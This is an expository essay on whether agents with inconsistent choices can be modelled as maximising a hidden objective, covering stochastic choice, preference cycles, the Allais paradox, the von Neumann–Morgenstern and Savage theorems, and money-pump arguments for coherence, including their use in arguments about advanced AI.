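# Can inconsistent agents be modelled as maximising a hidden objective?

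## What it means for choices to be inconsistent

Standard models in decision theory assume that an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, has a utility function. This function assigns each option a number, and the models predict that the agent takes the option with the highest number. Observers cannot see these numbers, so they use the agent's choices to infer a hidden objective that it supposedly maximises. This works well when the agent chooses consistently, but agents often do not. They may give different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Whether such an agent can still be described as maximising something depends largely on what "inconsistent" means.

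If a host offers an agent tea or coffee on ten occasions and the agent takes tea seven times, several explanations are possible. The agent may like tea better and have picked up the wrong cup three times. It may want tea on most days and coffee on the others. It may enjoy variety and aim for roughly this mixture. Or its choices may not reflect any preference.

### Menus, preferences and utility

A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice, here tea and coffee. An option's *choice probability* is the share of times the agent picks it when the same menu comes round repeatedly. On a menu of two the probabilities sum to one, so 0.7 for tea leaves 0.3 for coffee. (Ten cups are thin evidence for that figure: an agent that tossed a fair coin each time would still take tea seven times or more in about 17 percent of such runs. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that the 0.7 would hold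 up over thousands of offers.)

A *preference* is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that an agent who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, also ranks tea at least as high as water. When both conditions hold on a finite set of options, we can rank the options, allowing ties, and give higher numbers to better options and equal numbers to tied ones. These numbers form a *utility representation*, a numerical function whose maximisation reproduces the agent's choices, whether or not the agent computes it. For the ranking tea, coffee, water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 work, and so do 100, 2, −5, since only the order matters. If either condition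 fails, no such numbers exist, because the ordering of numbers is itself complete and transitive.

Whether an agent's preferences must be complete depends on what a preference is. Many economists equate preference with choice, which makes completeness automatic because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, and an agent may lack such a judgement, as in the Encyclopedia's example of comparing making two more people literate with having two more people live to sixty. An agent with no view about tea and coffee still chooses one, so a 70/30 split in its choices could come from a missing preference or a weak one.

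Many choices involve chance. A *lottery* is an option that yields its outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a faulty vending machine that delivers tea with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Its *expected utility* is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If tea has utility 10 and nothing has utility 0, the machine has expected utility 8, so an agent that maximises expected utility would choose it over a guaranteed coffee with utility 7. If the coffee had utility 9 instead, the agent would choose the coffee, even though it would still prefer tea to coffee, so the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order.

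### Variability, cycles and broken rules about risk

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, distinguish *variability*, where the agent's preferences change over time, from structural inconsistency, where its preferences conflict with the axioms of expected utility theory. One kind of structural inconsistency, a preference cycle, rules out any utility function over the options, whereas another, violating the axioms about risk, may rule out only expected utility maximisation.

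So far, the tea drinker has shown only variability, meaning that it gives different answers to the same question. This is common. Tomasz Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) describes the share of reversals in experiments as substantial, whether days or minutes separate the trials. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) gives three explanations: the agent's preferences fluctuate, the agent has stable preferences but makes mistakes, or the agent wants to randomise. The explanation matters in practice, because a considerate host should always pour tea if the three coffees were mistakes, but should keep asking if the agent's tastes change.

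A 70/30 split also doesn't show how much more the agent likes tea, because it may partly reflect how hard the options are to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the example of laptops that differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage. Choices between them are more random because they are hard to compare.

Choices can form a cycle even when a person would choose the same way every time. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore takes the applicant with the higher IQ only when the gap exceeds 3 points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. Suppose applicant X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on IQ.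 The employer would make the same three choices again, yet no utility function can represent them, because it would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X).

Tversky then built gambles to provoke this pattern. Across five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. When choosing between adjacent gambles, one participant chose the larger prize between 75 and 85 percent of the time, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85 percent of the time. Because people's answers varied, Tversky counted an option as preferred when a person chose it more than half the time, and by that standard this participant's preferences form a cycle.

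But the standard can mislead. Regenwetter and his co-authors imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two out of three places on campus: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. She always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the choices from all three days are added together.

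Shifting rankings cannot explain every pattern. A second adviser picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C only 70 percent. Any transitive ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Each of those happens on 10 percent of occasions, so C can beat A on at most 20 percent, but this adviser picks C over A on 30 percent. No mixture of transitive rankings can reproduce the second adviser's choices, even though the majority choices follow the order A, B, C.

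Researchers still disagree about how often people's preferences are truly cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and found many of the data sets consistent with transitive preferences that vary. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to induce cycles and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with noise. A count of majority choices is therefore poor evidence of cycles, but it would be rash to attribute them all to shifting tastes.

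An agent can also rank all its options from best to worst and still violate the *independence axiom*, a rule about risk. The axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one the agent prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. But many of them also choose $2,500 on 33 tickets over $2,400 on 34.

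Set the utility of nothing at zero. Under expected utility, taking the certain money requires

u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400), or 0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500).

Taking the $2,500 on 33 tickets requires 0.33 u(2500) > 0.34 u(2400), while taking the certain $2,400 requires the reverse, so no utilities fit both choices. The choices still fit a ranking without cycles, from best to worst: the certain $2,400, the gamble with 99 winning tickets, $2,500 on 33 tickets, and $2,400 on 34. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) attributes such choices to a certainty effect, in which people give too much weight to outcomes they regard as certain.

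Random variation in choices can also look like this sort of inconsistency. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies a simpler form called the common ratio effect. Let A be a guaranteed payment and B a chance of a larger one, and let C and D be the same two options with the chances of winning scaled down by a common factor. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers A to B exactly when it prefers C to D. But the scaling also shrinks the difference in expected utility, so random errors of a given size reverse the choice between C and D more often. Such an agent might choose A over B 80 percent of the time and C over D only 60 percent of the time, and a careless test would record a violation.

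They propose testing only whether the majority choice flips. A survey of 143 experiments had found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78 percent of them. Under the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41 percent and its reverse in 7 percent. In newer data covering a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10 percent. The violation still appears after correcting for noise, but its frequency depends heavily on which lotteries the experimenter picks.

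### Measuring the spread of choices

Variability comes in degrees, and entropy is a common measure of it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the measure for the study of messages. For choice probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The quantity −log pᵢ measures how surprising it is to see option i chosen. It is zero if the option was certain and grows as the option becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

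| Choice probabilities | Working | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50, a fair coin | 0.347 + 0.347 | 0.693 |
| 70/30, the tea drinker | 0.250 + 0.361 | 0.611 |
| 90/10 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.325 |
| 100/0, a certain choice | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The last row uses the convention that 0 log 0 = 0. An even split over a menu of n options gives the highest possible entropy, log n. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is better, so an agent that chose coffee seven times and tea three times would also score 0.611.

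Other formulas could measure spread, but the Shannon–Khinchin axioms, which *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reviews, single out this one. Among other things, they require that entropy vary continuously with the probabilities and that adding an impossible outcome leave it unchanged. The most important axiom is additivity: uncertainty must be the same whether one calculates it all at once or in stages. Suppose the tea drinker, having settled on tea, picks black or green with equal chance. In stages, the entropy is 0.611 for tea or coffee plus 0.7 × 0.693 for the kind of tea, or about 1.096. Calculating it directly from the probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 gives the same result. Two alternative measures, Rényi and Tsallis entropy, keep the other axioms but change additivity.

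### What a hidden objective might be

Suppose an observer has found a function that fits the tea drinker's choices. On the *as-if reading*, the function summarises those choices. The agent behaves as if it maximised this quantity, and the observer makes no claim about what happens inside the agent. On the *realist reading*, the quantity exists in the agent and causes its choices.

Two agents can make the same choices now but respond differently when circumstances change. For example, one agent might choose between tea and coffee by weighing up how much it would enjoy each, with some fluctuation from day to day, while another consults a list of random digits and takes tea on 0 to 6. Both take tea 70 percent of the time, so one function summarises both. But if the host buys better coffee, the first agent will drink more of it and the second will not. A summary that fits past choices can be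 used to predict new ones only if something in the agent connects the new choices to the past ones.

Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls the corresponding views of utility mentalistic (utilities are psychologically real) and behaviouristic (they merely represent preferences). He says philosophers typically hold the first view and economists the second. He prefers the mentalistic view for describing what agents do, but argues that theorists need the behaviouristic one to say what agents should do. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, is closer to the economists, arguing that even theorists who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally.

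Either reading presupposes a *description of the problem*, which is the list of states, options and outcomes used to state the choice. A walker deciding about an umbrella faces two states (rain, no rain), two options (take it, leave it) and outcomes such as getting wet. A utility representation assigns numbers to items on the list but doesn't determine what the items are, and whether an agent counts as inconsistent can depend on them. Suppose the tea drinker's seven teas all came in the afternoon and the three coffees all in the morning. The agent's choices vary if the list contains only "tea" and "coffee", but if it distinguishes morning drinks from afternoon drinks, there are two menus and the agent always makes the same choice from each. The philosopher John Broome argues that a description should include whatever features of the context affect how the agent sees an option. But with no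 limit on such refinements, the ten occasions become ten different menus, and no agent could ever be inconsistent.

There are three competing positions on agents like the tea drinker. Consistency theorems, such as those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, imply that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Models of noise or shifting tastes keep utility but add errors to the agent's choices or let the utility function change between occasions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) sets out to justify models in which the agent maximises expected utility plus an *entropy term*, which grows with the entropy of its choice probabilities. In these models, taking tea seven times in ten can maximise the objective.

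## What von Neumann and Morgenstern and Savage proved

The case for treating agents as implicit optimisers rests mainly on two theorems. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions, the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a probability for every event from preferences alone, so someone who knew only what an agent would choose could apparently work out what it wants and what it expects.

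This is a strong claim because it doesn't depend on finding anything inside the agent. Each condition sounds modest, yet together they leave only one way of choosing between lotteries. Suppose an agent follows a rule of thumb, such as picking the lottery whose worst outcome is least bad. If the rule satisfies all four conditions, the agent maximises expected utility whether it means to or not. If the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, the rule must break one of them. (The worst-outcome rule breaks continuity, the third condition below.)

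### Four conditions on lotteries

The four conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and they apply to every lottery over a finite list of outcomes. The previous section introduced all of them except *continuity*, which requires that if an agent prefers lottery L to M, and M to N, then it is indifferent between M and some mixture of L and N.

Completeness is a stronger condition here than with tea and coffee alone, because the agent must also be able to compare a 31 percent chance of tea with a 57 percent chance of coffee, and every other such pair. Continuity is also strict. It requires someone who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, to find some gamble between two dollars and death exactly as good as a certain dollar. This is less implausible than it sounds, because people do cross busy roads to save a dollar. An agent that would refuse even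 the smallest chance of death for money violates the condition.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement of the theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability that L yields the outcome ω. Each side is an expected utility.

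### Building the utility function

The proof shows how to construct u. Suppose a drinker, unlike the one in the previous section, consistently ranks tea above coffee, coffee above water, and water above nothing. We set u(tea) = 1 for the best outcome and u(nothing) = 0 for the worst. To find u(coffee), we offer the drinker a choice between coffee for certain and a vending machine that delivers tea with probability p and nothing otherwise. The drinker chooses the machine at p = 0.9 and the coffee at p = 0.3. Continuity guarantees a value of p in between at which the two options are equally good. If that value is 0.6, then u(coffee) = 0.6. The same procedure might give u(water) = 0.2.

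These two measurements determine how the drinker will choose between lotteries not yet offered. Suppose machine L delivers coffee or water with equal probability, and machine M delivers tea with probability 0.3, coffee with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.6. The drinker finds coffee exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of tea, and water exactly as good as a 0.2 chance, so independence lets us replace each drink with its equivalent chance of tea. Machine L then amounts to a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 chance of tea, and machine M to a 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance, so the drinker chooses L. These chances are also the machines' expected utilities, because on this scale a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery.

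The substitution assumes that only the final probabilities matter. So the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that enjoys suspense and would rather win its tea in a two-stage lottery than in a one-stage lottery with the same odds.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add a constant to them all, without changing any comparison. By the theorem, no other changes preserve the representation. Multiplying the drinker's utilities by 10 and adding 5 turns 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 into 15, 11, 7 and 5. Tea has five times the utility of water on the old scale and about twice on the new one, so "five times as good" has no meaning here. But the step from water to coffee equals the step from coffee to tea on both scales. Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2019) explains that such ratios of differences can measure an agent's aversion to risk.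 For example, if someone finds a certain $400 as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, their utility for $400 is halfway between their utilities for nothing and $1,000. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes calculating with expected values legitimate. Utility in this sense isn't money or pleasure, and an agent that cares only about other people can have a utility function too.

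### Savage's theorem

A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella has no stated odds of rain, unlike someone using a vending machine labelled with its odds. Savage therefore starts with only states of the world, outcomes, *acts* that assign an outcome to each state, and the agent's preferences between those acts. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is the act that yields "wet" if it rains and "dry with free hands" if it doesn't.

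Savage replaces independence with the *sure-thing principle*, under which an agent's preference between two acts does not depend on the states where both acts have the same outcome. Suppose bet F gives tea if tomorrow is rainy and coffee if cloudy, bet G gives coffee if rainy and tea if cloudy, and both give water if sunny. An agent that prefers F to G must still prefer F if both bets instead give nothing on a sunny day.

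Savage infers an agent's beliefs from its choices between bets with the same prize. If an agent prefers "tea if it stays dry" to "tea if it rains", it presumably thinks dry weather is more likely. Another of Savage's axioms requires the same choice of bet when the prize is coffee. To turn "more likely" into a number, Savage needs events that one can divide as finely as one likes, such as sequences of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent doesn't care which sequence it bets on, each has probability 1/1,024. Suppose it prefers betting on rain to betting on any 307 of the sequences, but prefers betting on any 308 of them to betting on rain. Its probability for rain then lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008, and more tosses would narrow the range.

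Once events have probabilities, acts can be treated as lotteries, and utilities can be derived much as before. If the agent finds a coffee as good as "tea if one of these 614 sequences comes up, otherwise nothing", the coffee has a utility of about 0.6. Savage's theorem shows that the probabilities are unique, and that the utilities are unique up to the choice of scale and zero point.

Savage's result requires strong assumptions about which acts exist. The agent must have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. Four drinks and three kinds of weather give 4³ = 64 acts. Thoma points out that some of the required acts are impossible in practice. For each outcome there must be a constant act that yields it in every state, including one that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which uses axioms by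 Ethan Bolker, needs fewer acts, but its theorem, unlike Savage's, does not yield a unique probability function.

### Agents that break the axioms

Both theorems apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, so they don't prove that every agent optimises something. That claim can't be used to predict behaviour if it is made true by assigning utility 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else, or by redescribing the outcomes until the agent's choices no longer conflict, because it is then also true of a falling stone.

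The tea drinker who took tea seven times in ten is already a difficult case, because the theorems start from a single, fixed set of preferences. If every choice reveals a preference, this drinker finds tea at least as good as coffee and coffee at least as good as tea, and so must be indifferent. Indifference cannot explain the 70/30 split, because it is equally compatible with 50/50 or 10/90. It also leads to a prediction that is probably false. If the host adds a biscuit to the coffee and the drinker likes biscuits, then by transitivity an indifferent drinker should take the coffee every time. A drinker who only takes coffee somewhat more often than before is not maximising any fixed utility function over these options.

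Giving up completeness does less damage. Thoma describes a common repair, which requires only that the agent's preferences could be completed without violating the other axioms. There are usually several ways to complete them, so a family of utility functions represents the agent's preferences instead of a single one.

Violations of independence are harder to repair. In the Allais choices from the previous section, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a slightly larger top prize, but prefer the chance at the larger prize when both options will probably pay nothing. Laying out the 100 tickets shows where these preferences conflict.

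| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,500 | nothing | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | nothing |
| D | $2,500 | nothing | nothing |

The common pattern is A over B and D over C. But on tickets 1 to 34, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. On the other 66 tickets, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. By the sure-thing principle, those 66 tickets should make no difference, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. The previous section's algebra ruled out every utility function when all tickets are equally likely, and supposing that the person has odd beliefs about the draw doesn't help either. If the three blocks of tickets have probabilities p, q and r, the expected utility of A minus that of B is

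p[u(2400) − u(2500)] + q[u(2400) − u(0)],

and C minus D gives the same expression, since r cancels in both. Choosing A over B requires this number to be at least zero, and strictly preferring D to C requires it to be negative. So no combination of probabilities and utilities fits the common pattern, as long as the outcomes are just amounts of money.

Random error may explain some Allais choices, but other violations of expected utility look systematic. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. The trip saves $10 in both cases. Expected utility could still fit these choices if the shoppers get a special pleasure from large percentage discounts. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility is made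 to include every habit and impulse in this way, the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

Even if an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, its choices don't fully reveal its beliefs. Inferring its beliefs from bets with tea as the prize assumes that tea is worth as much to it in the rain as in dry weather. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains what happens without that assumption.

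Suppose that, for any two prizes, an agent doesn't care which one it gets if it rains and which one it gets if it stays dry. Savage's theorem then gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each. But we can change these to 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather, provided that we also multiply every utility in the rain by 1.5 and every utility in dry weather by 0.75. Take an act whose outcomes originally have utility 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't:

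| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 1/2 × 8 = 4 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 | 6 |
| Altered version | 1/3 × 12 = 4 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 6 |

The same cancellation happens for every act, because 1/3 × 1.5 and 2/3 × 0.75 both equal 1/2. Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. The choices therefore can't show whether the agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values a hot drink equally in both, or thinks rain half as likely as dry weather and values everything twice as much when it rains. The same method works for any other probabilities above zero if the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one.

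Savage's axioms exclude some agents whose utilities depend on the state, such as one that prefers tea to ice cream in the rain and ice cream to tea in the sun. But they allow an agent that ranks outcomes the same way in every state and cares more about the differences between them in some states than in others. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that utilities don't vary between states, and choices in Savage's setting can't test that assumption. According to a common view, choices can separate beliefs from utilities only when the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't necessary, and that expected utility is more exposed to the problem than some rival models.

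### Whether the theorems justify or explain anything

Philosophers disagree about what the theorems show about an agent who satisfies every axiom, even setting aside the problem of state-dependent utilities. The theorems prove that one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, but Meacham and Weisberg note that one can also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows what would endanger her, yet he still prefers, and chooses, to keep her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

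Meacham and Weisberg argue against every version of the further psychological claim that real people's beliefs and desires must match the numbers from the theorem. If the claim is empirical, the evidence counts against it, because people break the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. Restricting it to people who satisfied all the axioms would avoid this evidence but leave nothing to support the claim. One could instead define beliefs and desires as whatever numbers the theorem provides, but then people who break the axioms have no beliefs or desires in this sense, and anyone who does have them maximises expected utility by definition.

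The same gap appears when philosophers use the theorems to say what agents should do. Suppose that drinking a glass of whisky has the highest expected utility given what Jones believes and wants, but Jones pours it down the sink. Jones still satisfies every axiom if a puritan who maximises expected utility would make all the same choices. The axioms alone therefore give Jones no reason to drink the whisky.

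Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that the orthodox approach gets the order of explanation backwards. On the orthodox view, an agent's preferences come first and theorists construct probabilities and utilities from them, whereas most people would suppose that the agent first has probabilities and utilities, and should then prefer options with higher expected utility. "Maximise expected utility" is not advice on the orthodox view, because an agent whose preferences conflict with particular probabilities and utilities doesn't have them.

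The axioms also exclude some gambles that a theory of choice might be expected to handle. In one such gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize has utility 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Any mixture that includes some chance of this gamble also has infinite expected utility, so none can be exactly as good as a cup of coffee, and continuity fails. The theorems avoid such cases by requiring utility to have an upper limit, but Easwaran notes that they don't justify any particular limit.

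Easwaran's alternative takes probabilities and utilities as given. It begins with dominance, which requires an agent to prefer an option that is better however things turn out, and then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent. If an agent should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it should prefer A to C. Enough steps of this kind yield all the preferences that expected utility theory requires. Someone who finds the Allais choices reasonable can change a step without rebuilding the theory. Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. Because the method starts from probabilities and utilities, it can't help an observer who has only an agent's choices.

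*Constructivists*, who regard utilities as only a summary of preferences, can accept much of this criticism. Holmes is no problem for them, because they never took the utility function to describe his desires. As Thoma explains, they treat expected utility theory as a standard of coherence, which requires an agent to have preferences that some utility function can represent. They can also say that the theorems help to explain behaviour, because a single pair of functions captures all of an agent's preferences. The philosopher David Velleman argues that this makes agents easier to understand, even for themselves, and so gives them a reason to be expected utility maximisers.

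Meacham and Weisberg answer that if "act as if you maximise expected utility" only means "satisfy the axioms", the theorem adds nothing, because the argument already assumed that agents should satisfy them. This is a good objection to using the theorems as a justification, but it is less convincing against using them for prediction. Two measurements were enough to predict the drinker's choice between machines L and M, which would be hard to see from the axioms alone.

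Constructivism is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden objective, because very different formulas can fit the same preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes several. In one, a function representing the agent's attitude to risk adjusts its degrees of confidence before they are used to weight the outcomes. Suppose an agent's choices fit expected utility with probabilities of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather. The same choices fit equally well if the agent's confidence in each is only 0.25 and the risk function takes the square root, since √0.25 = 0.5.

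For a constructivist, these are two descriptions of the same agent. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a realist view on which some alternative formulas, such as one that multiplies where the usual formula adds, only change the notation, like measuring a length on a different scale. But the version with an attitude to risk and the version in which utilities depend on the weather each give a different account of the agent's psychology.

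The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that the derived numbers may not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that a match is the best explanation of preferences that satisfy the axioms. That inference is reasonable for an agent that satisfies the axioms, but much weaker for people, who often don't. The theorems also give no reason why an agent should satisfy the axioms. A common argument for satisfying them is that inconsistent agents lose out. Levine, for example, notes that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it poorer.

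## Arguments that capable agents must be consistent

If inconsistency causes losses, a capable agent would presumably notice them and become consistent, and the theorems would then apply to it. The standard example is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus a payment.

### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, in which a dean in 1955 offers a job candidate one of three contracts.

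| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank is worth $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

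A candidate who knows what is coming can avoid this. Suppose the dean announces all three swaps in advance and charges $20 for the last one only. The candidate can foresee that, after accepting B, they would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus $20. The candidate prefers C to that, so they stop at C and pay nothing.

Gustafsson's solution is to ask for the money first. The dean offers to settle on contract A immediately for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B, and after another refusal, C. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A for free. We can work out what happens by starting from the end:

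- At the last offer, the candidate would take C, because C beats A.
- At the second offer, the choice is therefore between B and C, and the candidate would take B.
- At the first offer, the choice is therefore between B and A minus $20. As long as the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, the candidate pays.

Foresight makes the candidate pay here. With enough rounds of offers, Gustafsson shows, the first payment can exceed a million dollars.

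The candidate could also decide in advance to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. But at the last offer, the candidate would have to keep A while preferring C, and Gustafsson argues that choosing against one's own preference is irrational. The candidate could instead stop preferring C, but would then be conceding that the original preferences were faulty.

### From rational agents to capable ones

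Gustafsson's conclusion is about what is rational, but some AI researchers have used similar examples to predict what advanced machines will be like. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system must act as if it maximises expected utility or else have vulnerabilities that waste its resources. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis, even if nobody is trying to exploit them.

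The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the fullest case of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls a strategy *dominated* if another available strategy does strictly better, and argues that agents which avoid dominated strategies will look as though they have utilities and probabilities. In one example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant and not the machine could do the reverse, saving two more lives and spending $900,000 less. Setting aside purchases too large for the budget, an administrator who leaves no such improvement to be made must be acting as if each life has the same price in dollars, even if they find the idea of a price offensive.

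Yudkowsky also builds a money pump from the common ratio effect, the simpler form of the Allais choices. Suppose a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether the person gets to play, and a switch selects either the certain $1 million, where it starts, or the 90 percent chance of $5 million. Before the toss, these options amount to a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, the options become a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to switch back.

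This pump has the same weakness as the dean's first pump. A person who looks ahead knows they will move the switch back, so they have no reason to pay the first penny. Gustafsson offers a more careful argument for independence, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his demonstrations aren't proofs, and refers readers who want the real argument to the complete class theorem.

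Even a sound money-pump argument doesn't show that an agent will be consistent, because the agent loses nothing until someone offers the trades. For example, a person can rank three pizza toppings in a circle without loss if nobody proposes a swap. Gustafsson cites evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, and suggests that those who revise their preferences have learned the lesson. But a person can also keep the cyclic preferences and avoid whoever offered the trades. If losses are what make agents consistent, we should expect the most consistency in frequent choices where inconsistency leads to large losses, and much less in choices that an agent rarely faces.

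### Options that an agent does not rank

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend in this way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of an agent that cannot rank its long-lost wedding album against a Fabergé egg. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. The agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, so it has a *preferential gap* between the two.

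Let A be the egg plus two dollars, A− the egg plus one dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and doesn't rank B against either. It starts with A, and someone offers it B for A. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. The same person then offers A− for B, and since the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, it may accept again. It has now exchanged the egg and two dollars for the egg and one dollar.

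The agent could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences, whereas the job candidate's preferences required paying. Gustafsson grants that this makes the scheme a poor one for the exploiter, who may end up having merely swapped the album for the egg. His stronger version adds two more options, the egg with no money and the album with a page missing, and assumes that the agent cannot rank any version of the egg against any version of the album. The agent starts with the egg and two dollars, and knows that it will receive these offers in turn until it accepts one:

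1. the egg and one dollar
2. the egg alone
3. the complete album
4. the album with a page missing.

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent will be cautious, avoiding any course that might end in something worse than the alternative and can't end in anything better. At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either way. Refusing the complete album at the third offer therefore risks ending up with the damaged one and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the complete album, so the agent would accept it. The second offer is then effectively a choice between the egg alone and the complete album, and again the agent might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks ending up with the egg alone, and the only other possibility is the complete album, which the agent doesn't prefer to the egg and one dollar. A cautious agent therefore accepts the first offer and loses a dollar it could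 have kept by refusing all four.

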